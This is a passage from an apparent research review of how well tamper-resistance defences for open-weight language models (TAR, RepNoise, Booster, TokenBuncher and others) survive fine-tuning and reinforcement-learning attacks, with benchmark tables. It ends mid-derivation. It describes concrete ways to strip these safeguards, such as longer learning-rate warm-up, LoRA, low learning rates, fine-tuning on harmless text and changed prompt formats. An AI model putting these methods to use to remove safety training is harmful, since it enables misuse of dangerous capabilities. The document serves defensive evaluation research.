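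In an MIT master's thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) attacked TAR with full-parameter fine-tuning and with methods that train far fewer parameters. TAR resisted better than a model with no safeguard, but the same attack succeeded from some initialisations and failed from others. Zhang calls this a critical security risk, since one success is enough for misuse.

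### The attacker's software

The evaluators also repeated the attacks with Hugging Face's standard fine-tuning trainer instead of each team's own attack code. Against RepNoise, the attacks were more consistent with this trainer and left the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one. Against TAR, they were also generally more reliable.

A mistake in the original RepNoise attack code probably explains part of the difference. Examples in a batch have different lengths, so the software pads the shorter ones with meaningless tokens that training normally ignores. The original code trained on this padding and on the prompts as well as on the harmful answers. Some of the training therefore went into predicting padding, which made the attack weaker than it appeared and the defence look more effective than it was.

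Qi and colleagues also found that about 75% of the test set appeared in the data used to train and attack RepNoise. The defence and the attack had both seen these test questions, so it is hard to say which side the overlap favoured. The evaluators then built separate sets, with 4,986 attack examples and 699 test questions, and again found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models.

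An attacker is more likely to use a popular, well-tested library than a research team's own code, so the second set of RepNoise results is the better guide to what would happen after release.

### A gentler start

TAR's original tests included attacks with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first steps. Qi and colleagues made the warm-up about three times as long and let the learning rate fall slowly afterwards. With about the same amount of computation, their attack consistently recovered most of the biology score, whereas the original had been erratic and sometimes failed.

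The longer warm-up works because it avoids instability at the start of the attack. Without it, TAR makes the gradients enormous within the first few steps, and the attacker's loss jumps. The evaluators suspect that the resulting updates damage the model too badly for it to recover its performance. With the longer warm-up, the loss falls smoothly towards zero.

The optimiser may prolong the damage. Adam divides each step by a running average of past gradient sizes, so a burst of huge gradients also shrinks the steps that follow. At Adam's usual settings, steps would still be about a fortieth of their normal length 500 steps after a single gradient 1,000 times the normal size. This would be consistent with the long plateau in the attacker's loss, but nobody has tested whether it is the cause.

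Tamirisa and colleagues interpret the same behaviour more favourably. During one attack, the model's predictions stayed close to uniform over the whole vocabulary for about 200 steps. TAR's entropy loss is designed to produce this result, and they present it as the method working as intended. The two accounts are compatible, since the explosive first steps may be how the model reaches that state. Tamirisa and colleagues also report that when the hazardous-knowledge score stays low after an attack, the general-knowledge score is low too. TAR therefore acts much like a self-destruction defence in practice, and an attacker who breaks the model can download it again and attack it more gently.

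This account also fits two of TAR's known weaknesses. One is to attacks with a much lower learning rate, which take small steps from the beginning. The other is to LoRA, which usually starts with one of its two matrices at zero, so its first changes to the model are tiny. Qi and colleagues confirm that LoRA largely breaks the safeguard and argue that this is a security failure if the threat model includes LoRA.

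### Harmless text brings the knowledge back

If a model had really lost its hazardous knowledge, training it on text without that knowledge shouldn't restore it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the corrected TAR model only on its retain set, using the gentler schedule. The retain set is harmless biology text on which TAR is meant to preserve the model's performance. The model recovered most of its WMDP biology score with both sets of attack code. In the developers' tests, training on harmless text had left the score at 24%, but those attacks started at the full learning rate.

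Learning from the retain set is unlikely to explain a recovery this large. The set is still biology text and could teach some of what the test covers, but 1,000 steps amount to only about one and a half passes over it. Stronger evidence is that, with some settings and seeds, fine-tuning on biology text also restored the model's scores on the chemistry and cybersecurity questions. Biology passages can hardly teach cybersecurity, so the model must have kept that knowledge and lost the ability to use it in the test.

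Not all harmless training has this effect. When Tamirisa and colleagues repeated their economics fine-tuning on the corrected model, its WMDP biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The subject was different from the one in the evaluators' test and the learning rate was lower, so it isn't clear which difference kept the knowledge hidden.

Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored a RepNoise-defended model's willingness to answer harmful questions. The evaluators tried two sets of examples, one that gives the model an obedient persona and one of ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had selected for their tendency to break safety training, and both had this effect. Rosati and colleagues had reported that RepNoise could mitigate both kinds of attack. The evaluators made 25 training passes over the examples and asked the test questions in the format of the fine-tuning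 data, and either choice might explain the disagreement. Their result is difficult to reconcile with the claim that RepNoise removes harmful information, although the method may well make that information harder to reach.

### A different way of asking

The original TAR model's knowledge was partly accessible without any fine-tuning. The standard WMDP test presents a bare multiple-choice question and takes as the answer whichever of the four letters the model assigns the highest probability. Qi and colleagues also put the questions into Llama 3's chat format, the layout used for conversations. The model then tended to reply in sentences, so they had GPT-4o and human readers pick out its answers. Accuracy was consistently above 45%, compared with 24.0% in the standard test.

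Even the special token that marks the start of a text made a difference. The table gives percentage accuracy on the biology questions, always taking the most probable letter as the answer.

| Model | Bare question | Chat format | Start marker | Chat format and start marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.1 | 56.5 | 73.2 | 50.2 |
| Original TAR | 24.0 | 30.0 | 39.8 | 35.4 |
| Corrected TAR | 28.1 | 25.1 | 24.3 | 25.1 |

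So the original TAR model scored near chance partly because it answered badly in one format. The chat format lowers even the undefended model's score, because the first token of a conversational reply often isn't a letter. The readers' figure of 45% is therefore the better estimate of what the original TAR model could still do.

This weakness came from the contaminated data that led the developers to retrain. The supposedly harmless instructions contained a lot of the material that TAR was meant to suppress, so the retain loss had been preserving it. The corrected model stays near chance in all four formats, and the evaluators found no jump when they read its full answers either. However, their fine-tuning results show that the model still had the knowledge.

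### What the original tests missed

Tamirisa and colleagues measured general ability in the biology experiment mainly with MMLU, where the model only has to choose a letter. Qi and colleagues added tests that require written answers and found far greater damage on those. The table shows scores for released models before any attack, as percentages except for MT-Bench, which runs from 1 to 10.

| Test | Undefended | Original TAR | Corrected TAR |
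|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful answers, HEx-PHI | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

These figures favour TAR, because the evaluators tested each model with and without the start marker and reported the better result. The corrected model solved 4.8% of the mathematics problems without the marker and 0.1% with it. Many of its answers were strings of unrelated words, code fragments and characters from several alphabets.

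TAR also worsened the model's answers to harmless biology questions. The evaluators had GPT-4o write 100 basic questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and checked by hand that none asked for knowledge useful for weapons. They then measured the perplexity of the answers, which is how unpredictable the text was to GPT-2, an older language model. Higher perplexity suggests less fluent text. The undefended model's answers scored 3.8, the original TAR model's 5.0 and the corrected model's 16.4. Cleaning the data suppressed hazardous biology more thoroughly but also did more damage to ordinary biology.

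Training for maximum entropy after an attack may have affected the released model, which would explain the nonsense. The nonsense also makes a low WMDP score harder to interpret, because a model that writes gibberish when asked to define an enzyme will do badly on weapons-related biology whether or not it has lost that knowledge.

TAR's biology version also weakened refusals, although it wasn't meant to affect them. The corrected model gave harmful answers to 18.8% of the HEx-PHI requests, more than four times the undefended model's rate. The evaluators suggest that the model lost some of the effect of its earlier refusal training, as often happens when a model is trained further on something else.

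### What the defenders can still claim

After the evaluation, TAR's developers narrowed their claim to consistent protection for about 500 steps, which the evaluators' 1,000-step repeats do not contradict. The narrower claim still has exceptions, because LoRA and low learning rates exceed 60% in the developers' own 500-step tests. The final paper also reports each attack's average over three seeds, whereas Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result. Its average of 53% for one attack with a cyclical learning rate could come from two runs at 67% and one at 25%.

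The evaluators acknowledge that TAR and RepNoise may still make attacks harder in some cases, and that later versions could be more durable. They also see value in weaker guarantees, such as preventing users from removing a safeguard by accident. TAR makes some attacks less reliable, so someone who tries one standard setting once may well fail.

The gentler TAR attack needed no more computation than the ones it replaced, so most of the extra effort for an attacker lies in finding settings that work. Only one person has to do this work, because anyone who succeeds can publish the settings or the altered model. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that tamper resistance makes an attack take more effort at first but that attackers can eventually get around it, and that developers cannot take back a released model once its defence has failed.

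## Tests across many attacks and other kinds of tampering

Qi and colleagues broke TAR and RepNoise by using attack settings that the defences' developers had not tried. TamperBench automates this kind of search. Hossain and colleagues used it to test 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had released. Each model faced nine attacks. Eight were forms of fine-tuning, two of which used only harmless text, and the ninth altered the model's internal activations.

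A search program ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, using earlier results to choose each trial's learning rate, number of steps (up to 1,024), schedule and prompt format. The researchers kept the most harmful of the trials that stayed within the benchmark's 10% cap on lost MMLU-Pro accuracy. They used fixed settings for the activation attack because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run.

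The cap changes some results substantially. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Guessing would score about 10%, because the questions have ten options.

### No model withstood every attack

On each of the 21 models, at least one attack reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 without breaking the cap. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the worst-case scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. The most damaging attack on 14 of the models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with wording used to get around refusals. Jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.84 over all the models, but full-parameter fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81, so an attacker loses little by using a standard method.

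Larger models were no more resistant to tampering in a smaller set of tests. After harmful LoRA fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a harmfulness score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. The smallest models had lower scores but were not really safer. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 after malicious attacks and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, but the two refused about equally often. The smaller model scored lower because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing.

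TAR was the only one of the five released defences that lowered the worst case by much, from 0.88 to 0.76. The TAR model was also far less capable before any attack, scoring about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of this loss came from formatting, because 22% of the TAR model's answers did not include the required letter. When a language model graded the answers and gave credit for correct ones without a letter, the score rose only to 0.24.

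TAR reduced average harm more than worst-case harm. After malicious attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. A refusal scores 0 on StrongREJECT, so TAR's average score was at most 0.62, while the undefended model's was 0.85. However, an attacker who tries all nine methods still gets most of what they want, even though any single method may fall short.

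The cap is also relative to each model's own score before the attack, so an attacked TAR model could pass with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.16, whereas the undefended model had to keep about 0.41. A successful attack on TAR may therefore produce a much less capable model than an attack on the undefended one. This helps the defence if the attacker has no other model to attack, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct is available without TAR.

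Contrastive representation learning (CRL) performed differently in two versions of the benchmark. CRL trains a model to have similar activations for all harmful prompts, so that the model cannot answer any of them in detail. In the February 2026 abstract, Hossain and colleagues listed it as a leading defence, under the name Triplet. In the later version, it helps against harmless fine-tuning, averaging 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, but both models average 0.85 after malicious attacks. The change may be due to more attack data, since the main attacks in the later version use 1,350 harmful examples, while one experiment still describes 64 as the default.

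### Seven rebuilt defences

Only a few defences have released models, so Hossain and colleagues also wrote or adapted code for seven: Booster, TAR, T-Vaccine, SDD, CRL, CTRL and RSN-Tune. CTRL rewrites the training data into more predictable text, and RSN-Tune retrains only the neurons that respond most consistently to harmful requests. The researchers applied each defence to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, mostly with the settings from its original paper, and then repeated the search for attacks.

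Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD changed the average StrongREJECT score after malicious attacks by at most 0.04 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from about 0.4 to below 0.1, but the attacked models averaged at least 0.70 on StrongREJECT.

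Faulty code could produce results like these, so the researchers checked each defence in a setting closer to its original one. Their version of Booster reduced the StrongREJECT score of an attacked Llama-2-7B from 0.18 to 0.03, and their version of T-Vaccine did better than its published result. TAR had a smaller effect, lowering the average score over five of its original attacks from 0.760 to 0.717. RSN-Tune showed no benefit, even with its developers' own code. SDD had little effect until the researchers raised its learning rate to 40 times the published value. The earlier results for Booster and T-Vaccine probably reflect a harder test rather than a coding error, but those for RSN-Tune and SDD are harder to interpret.

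The damage to general ability also needs careful interpretation. Training a Llama model on CTRL's data without CTRL's rewriting lowered its MMLU-Pro score just as much, so the drop came from the data or training settings rather than the rewriting. The T-Vaccine paper had measured usefulness only after fine-tuning on a new task. A fine-tuning service might accept a model that performs poorly until customers train it, but few people would want to download such a model.

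### Weak and strong attacks

Several of these defences were built for fine-tuning services, where an attacker can hide only a few harmful examples in an upload. Hossain and colleagues therefore designed a weaker LoRA attack that runs for at most 64 steps on data that is 2% harmful. At the benchmark's usual batch size of 16, a full 64-step attack would train the model on about 20 harmful examples.

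They tested two defences in three stages:

1. They searched for the most effective weak attack on the undefended model.
2. They searched for the defence settings that best resisted that attack.
3. They searched again for the best weak and strong attacks on the resulting model.

Tuned Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but it cut Llama-3-8B's only from 0.56 to 0.41. A version of TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 0.39 to 0.22. After the strong attack, every defended model scored at least 0.82, whether or not the researchers had tuned its defence.

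The Booster result on Qwen3-8B is more convincing because the third stage let the attacker adapt to the finished defence. Booster can protect a model against a small amount of harmful data, even if the attacker chooses the training settings. This would help a fine-tuning service that limits the length of training and screens uploads, but it would be of little use for open weights.

The strong attack had both more steps and a higher share of harmful data, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers also tuned the defences only against the weak attack. The protection did not carry over to the strong attack, but tuning against the strong attack might have found settings that resist it better. This would take a lot of compute, since each trial requires training a defence and then attacking it.

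The version of TAR in this experiment comes from the T-Vaccine code and simulates one step of plain gradient descent, whereas the original simulates 64 steps with AdamW. The results therefore provide little evidence about long simulated attacks, and the same is true of any other comparison that takes its TAR baseline from this code.

### Scoring the whole attack

TamperBench measures the model when the attack is over. A defence that holds for 400 steps and then collapses gets the same result as one that fails after 50, though the first makes the attacker do more work. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, instead measure the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and calculate a tamper resistance integral:

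$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\; dt$$

Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong at step $t$, and capability is its average accuracy on MMLU and two other general tests. The published values are all below 1, so they are evidently averages over the run.

Multiplying before averaging prevents a model from scoring higher for being safe and capable at different times. Suppose a model is perfectly safe but has no capability for the first half of an attack, and is fully capable but completely unsafe for the second half. Its safety and capability both average 0.5, and the product of those averages is 0.25. The integral of safety times capability is 0, because the model was never safe and capable at the same time.

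Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked eleven models using four full-parameter attacks adapted from the TAR paper. TAR's corrected biology model came last, with a score of 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. The undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.316, and a model defended with latent adversarial training scored 0.321. Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence, came first with 0.358.

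TAR ranked last because of its low capability. Over the attack, its safety averaged 0.917 and its capability 0.144, which means that it answered about 8% of the biology questions and 14% of the others correctly. Guessing would score about 25% on questions with four options, so the model must often have failed to give a valid answer, which agrees with the missing answer letters in TamperBench. TAR's high safety score is therefore partly a sign of a broken model, since a model that merely lacked the knowledge would score about 0.75.

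The integral is less useful for comparing models that are not broken. If a model has the same accuracy $a$ on hazardous and ordinary questions, its score is $a(1-a)$, which is highest when $a$ is 0.5. A mediocre undefended model can therefore score higher than a strong one without being any more resistant to tampering. Small differences in the ranking may also be noise, since each test has only 100 questions. Halving the attack's batch size changed one model's score by 0.022, more than four times the gap between latent adversarial training and the undefended Llama. The undefended baseline is also Llama 3.1, while the defended models derive from Llama 3.

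### Whether one test predicts another

A developer can't run every attack before releasing a model, so it would help if resistance to one attack predicted resistance to others. Che, Casper and colleagues tested whether it does on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They made 64 of these by applying eight methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge and saving eight versions during each training run. The other was TAR's released model. They attacked each version with five kinds of adversarial prompt and six kinds of tampering, and recorded how much each attack raised the WMDP biology score.

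Three combinations of the eleven attacks accounted for 89% of the variation between models. This suggests that the attacks exploit a few shared weaknesses, but it does not mean that any one attack can stand in for the rest. Results for the different adversarial prompts were closely correlated (0.78 to 0.97), whereas results for harmful fine-tuning correlated only weakly with those for other attacks. Results for LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning also differed considerably from each other, so a model that passes a full-parameter test may still fail against LoRA, as TAR did.

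Fine-tuning attacks are a better guide to how badly a model could do against prompt attacks. The stronger of the LoRA and full-parameter attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. It also did at least as well as a private prompt attack, which the UK AI Security Institute ran on the same models, on 60 of the 65. A defence that survived both kinds of fine-tuning would therefore probably resist prompt attacks too, but resistance to prompt attacks is poor evidence of resistance to fine-tuning.

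These relationships may not hold for defences that simulate an attack, because of how Che and colleagues weighted the models. Each model counted in proportion to an unlearning score:

$$S = \frac{\text{fall in WMDP accuracy} - \text{fall in general ability}}{\text{original WMDP accuracy} - 0.25}$$

The best TAR model lowered WMDP accuracy by 0.42 but also lowered the measure of general ability by 0.38, giving a score of $0.04 / 0.45 \approx 0.09$. Representation rerouting, which redirects the activations for hazardous text, lowered WMDP accuracy by 0.44 and general ability by only 0.01, for a score of 0.96. TAR therefore had about a tenth as much influence on the analysis as the best method without simulated attacks.

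The other methods' higher scores did not persist after fine-tuning. For each method, the table shows results for the model with the best unlearning score. The MT-Bench scores are divided by 10.

| Method | WMDP biology before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
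| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

None of the fine-tuning attacks ran for more than 50 steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 passages of harmless biology text raised the WMDP score by over 25 points. At most one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised TAR's score by more than 10 points. Simulating attacks during training evidently gives some protection that the other methods don't, but the TAR model could barely hold a conversation, so Che and colleagues call its resistance unremarkable.

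### Why the results for TAR conflict

TAR looks slightly better than no defence in TamperBench, but much worse than ordinary safety training in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, which introduced PATCHER. The first two rows below give StrongREJECT scores from TamperBench, and the others give attack success rates from the PATCHER paper. Lower is safer for both measures.

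| Model and test | Comparison model | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, released TAR, worst attack | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rebuilt TAR, average of malicious attacks | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rebuilt TAR, AdvBench prompts | 56.0% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, rebuilt TAR, AdvBench prompts | 56.2% | 92.4% |
| Llama3-8B, released TAR, AdvBench prompts | 90.7% | 80.8% |
| Llama3-8B, released TAR, HEx-PHI prompts | 91.3% | 76.2% |
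| Llama3-8B, released TAR, BeaverTails prompts | 48.3% | 64.8% |

Different comparison models explain part of the conflict. Hossain and colleagues compare TAR with the chat model it started from. PATCHER's developers compare it with a model that had 15,000 steps of extra safety training on the same kind of data as the attack. TAR could be better than the original chat model and still be worse than a model with a lot of extra ordinary safety training.

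The starting model probably explains most of the rest. TAR's version for refusals relies on the model already having refusal training. PATCHER's developers began with models that had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse, so that earlier safety training would not affect the results. That was reasonable for PATCHER, which teaches refusals as part of its training, but it meant that TAR had to create refusals when it was designed to preserve them.

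TAR also had far fewer examples to learn from. The developers ran 250 outer steps with four pairs of answers in each batch. If they used one batch per outer step, as in the original method, TAR trained on about 1,000 pairs, while ordinary safety training used 60,000 examples, including repeats. TAR's own developers had used only 100 outer steps, but that may be enough to reinforce existing refusals, while even 250 may be too few to teach a model to refuse from scratch.

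The Llama3-8B results fit this explanation. The developers ran out of memory while training TAR on this model, so they used the officially released version instead. It did better than ordinary safety training on two of the three sets of prompts. This time the comparison is uneven in TAR's favour, because the released model started from Meta's chat model and kept some of Meta's refusal training. The results therefore don't show how much of the advantage came from TAR.

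Settings vary widely between tests that all use the name TAR:

| Version | Simulated steps per update | Updates | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, for knowledge | 64 | 750 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Original, for refusals | 64 | 100 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| PATCHER comparison | 64 | 250 | Models without refusal training |
| Che and colleagues' version | 16 | 200 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
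| Kuo and colleagues' version | 4 to 16 | 750 | Llama, Qwen and Gemma chat models |
| T-Vaccine code | 1 | varied | Three 8-billion-parameter models in TamperBench |

The original knowledge version simulates 48,000 attack steps in total, and Che and colleagues' version simulates 3,200. If longer simulated attacks give more protection, as TAR's developers found, versions with shorter ones should do worse. Che and colleagues report a good result for TAR, but their table may describe the released model, because the scores it lists, 28% on WMDP biology and 54% on MMLU, are almost identical to that model's published scores.

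Results also depend on how a test summarises its attacks. PATCHER's developers averaged five runs of one attack, whereas TamperBench's headline figure uses the most successful of many attempts. The choice of judge can also change the size of the effect. With a second automatic StrongREJECT judge, the released TAR model averaged 0.41 after malicious attacks in TamperBench, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. That is a substantial benefit, though it came with the same loss of ability.

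The evidence is most reliable for the released Llama models, which several teams have tested independently. These models resist many fine-tuning attacks better than the model they came from, but they fail against some and are much less useful. For other starting models, the evidence mostly shows how other people's attempts to train TAR turned out. Those results are still informative, because a developer who wanted to protect a new model would also have to attempt the training.

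### Reinforcement learning

The simulated attackers in TAR, Booster, PATCHER and CTRAP train the model on written examples of harmful answers. An attacker can instead use reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did when it removed the refusals from gpt-oss. This requires harmful prompts and a reward model to score the answers, but no example answers, because the model generates its own.

*Token Buncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning attacks with supervised fine-tuning attacks, using equal computing budgets. Models attacked with reinforcement learning were more likely to answer harmful requests, and their loss of ability on ordinary tasks was 25.2% smaller. They also scored 50.1% higher on a modified version of WMDP that tests more complex harmful tasks. Supervised fine-tuning pulls a model towards the style and quality of the answers the attacker has collected,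 which may be poor, while a model trained with reinforcement learning can keep using its own best writing and reasoning.

Defences built for supervised attacks gave little protection against reinforcement learning. RepNoise reduced the harmfulness score after the attack by 2.7%, and CTRAP, which simulates one supervised step, reduced it by 10.1%. Feng and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning follows a fairly predictable path, which a defender can simulate, whereas reinforcement learning explores many paths. These two results don't show whether a longer simulation such as TAR's would protect better. A defender could also put reinforcement learning in the inner loop, but the simulated attacker would then have to generate and score whole answers at every step.

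Feng and colleagues' own defence, TokenBuncher, simulates no attack. It removes something that reinforcement learning needs, which is variety in the model's answers. In one common algorithm, the model writes $K$ answers to the same prompt, and answer $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all $K$ answers are the same refusal, they get the same reward, every $R_i - \bar{R}$ is zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With eight answers per prompt, a model that complies 1% of the time produces at least one harmful answer for about 8% of prompts. A model that complies 0.01% of the time does so for fewer than one prompt in a thousand.

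TokenBuncher therefore trains the model to have low entropy on harmful prompts, so that it gives nearly the same safe answer every time. TAR's knowledge version instead maximises entropy after a simulated attack. Minimising entropy on a fixed set of prompts did not generalise to new prompts, so Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning for the defence as well, rewarding low entropy.

A second component adds small random changes to the probabilities of unlikely tokens when the prompt is harmful. These changes have little effect in normal use. But an attack that shifts probability towards unlikely tokens also amplifies the noise, so the model's answers to harmful requests become incoherent.

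Across three models and four reinforcement-learning algorithms, TokenBuncher reduced the harmfulness score by 52.4% on average and lowered performance on ordinary tasks by only 0.3%. This made the attacks much less effective, though about half of the harmfulness remained on average. The defence still worked when the attacker changed the training settings or rewarded high entropy to undo it.

An attacker can also combine methods, first using supervised fine-tuning to make the model produce some harmful answers, which reinforcement learning can then reward. Feng and colleagues combine TokenBuncher with a defence such as SEAM, which is designed to resist supervised attacks, and report that the combined attack then damages the model's usefulness. The protection therefore also depends on the second defence, and SEAM worked poorly when Kuo and colleagues trained their own version.

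Some tampering requires no training. Kuo and colleagues found that models defended against fine-tuning were still vulnerable to this kind of tampering, though models defended with TAR were less vulnerable than those defended with SEAM.

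## Why resistance fades as the attacker keeps training

A defender has to finish protecting a model before its release, while the attacker chooses afterwards how long to train. To test how much this advantage matters, Zloczower and colleagues ran an ordinary harmful fine-tuning attack for three epochs, without adapting it to any defence. The idea of running the attack for longer comes from research on other adversarial attacks, where evaluators check whether doubling the number of iterations raises the success rate, because few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

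### One attack, continued for 3,375 steps

The researchers applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and sharpness-aware unlearning) to each of four open-weight chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-beta. They then attacked each defended and undefended model by fine-tuning it with LoRA on 9,000 harmful answers from BeaverTails, at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones. They measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points in each run. Harmfulness was the average StrongREJECT score on 1,000 unseen harmful prompts, and capability was the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

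All 72 defended models were more harmful after fine-tuning than at release. Their harmfulness scores rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference after three epochs. In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over the same range of training as in the undefended model, so many of the defences did not delay the rise for long.

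The table gives four runs at the highest learning rate.

| Model and defence | Harmfulness at release | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Vaccine | 0.013 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| Zephyr, CTRAP | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| Qwen3, VAA | – | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| Zephyr, VAA | – | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine made the model both more harmful and more capable. On Qwen3 with VAA, harmfulness peaked at 0.363, then fell as capability dropped almost to the level of random guessing. A copy saved earlier might have been more useful to the attacker than the broken final model.

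VAA on Zephyr was the clear exception, where harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. But VAA had lowered Zephyr's capability from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack, so some of the apparent safety may come from vaguer answers.

### What the experiment leaves open

Comparing defended and undefended models under the same attack is more informative than the count of 72, which doesn't measure how much the defences helped. Undefended models also become more harmful under attack, and a defence that limited the increase to 0.022 would have worked.

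Longer training also meant more data for most of the relevant period, because every batch in the first 1,125 steps contained new examples. Later epochs repeated them. PATCHER's developers found that new examples helped an attacker more than extra steps did, so some of the fading may be due to the size of the dataset, which was nine times larger than in many earlier tests.

Each run used a single random seed, one dataset and one kind of attack. The questions that measured capability were also used to choose settings for four of the defences. Most importantly for defences that simulate attacks, the experiment did not include TAR, AntiDote or PATCHER. The only such defences it tested were Booster and CTRAP, which each simulate one step, so the results give no direct evidence about defences that simulate many steps.

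Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing evidence in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*. They defended Llama-2-7B with TAR, RepNoise or their own method, BECON, then attacked it by fine-tuning with LoRA on purely harmful data for up to 100 epochs. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

| Epochs of attack | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
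| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

The three methods work differently and failed at different times, but after 100 epochs they were within 3.3 points of one another. TAR had already lost most of its protection after five epochs, despite its 64 simulated steps. However, this was a Llama-2 version of TAR, and other teams' versions have often done worse than the original.

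### The finite-attacker argument

Zloczower and colleagues explain why resistance fades in terms of what a defence's training loss can represent. They use "anchoring" for defences that try to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour, and treat self-destruction as the alternative. They find four kinds of loss across the two strategies.

| What the loss represents | Defences | Where the training stops |
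|---|---|---|
| Small changes to weights or activations | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, sharpness-aware unlearning, LoX, AntiDote | At the largest change allowed |
| Harmful information in the activations | RepNoise, KT-IPA | At the activations the model has before release |
| A simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, KT-IPA | At the end of the simulation |
| A link between harmful and ordinary learning | SEAM, SDD | At the weights where the defender trained the link |

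Without further training, LoX strengthens the main directions of the weight change that safety training produced. KT-IPA appears twice because it both scrambles activations and trains against simulated attacks.

Every loss in the table models an attacker with limited reach, and after release the defender's loss no longer influences the weights. An attacker who keeps training will therefore eventually move the weights beyond what the loss covered, and the protection will no longer apply.

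The first two steps are true, but they show only that protection beyond the simulated attack isn't guaranteed. Machine learning depends on models generalising beyond their training examples, and resistance to fine-tuning sometimes generalises too. Training against 16 simulated steps let MLAC protect a small classifier from attacks of up to 1,000 steps, and SEAM models, trained without any simulated attack, still collapsed in attacks of 50,000 steps. PATCHER's bound on step mismatch doesn't determine whether protection extends further, because it is only an upper limit on the error.

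A short simulation would be enough if the harmful loss had a shallow valley near the released weights and gradient descent with small steps settled at the bottom. If 50 steps reached the bottom, another 5,000 identical steps would leave the model there. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons not to rely on this: such high-loss valleys are rare in deep networks, finding them can be computationally infeasible, and an attacker can escape them by adding noise to the training.

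No defence can stop an attacker who has the resources to train a harmful model from scratch. A defence's practical value depends on how much extra training it requires of the attacker, and how many resources the defender needs to increase that amount.

### A delay in two weights

A toy model with two weights, $w$ and $v$, shows how resistance can look complete and then disappear. The model's harmful skill is the product $wv$, and the attacker minimises

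$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - wv)^2$$

so the attack is complete when $wv = 1$. A gradient step of size $\alpha$ changes the weights to

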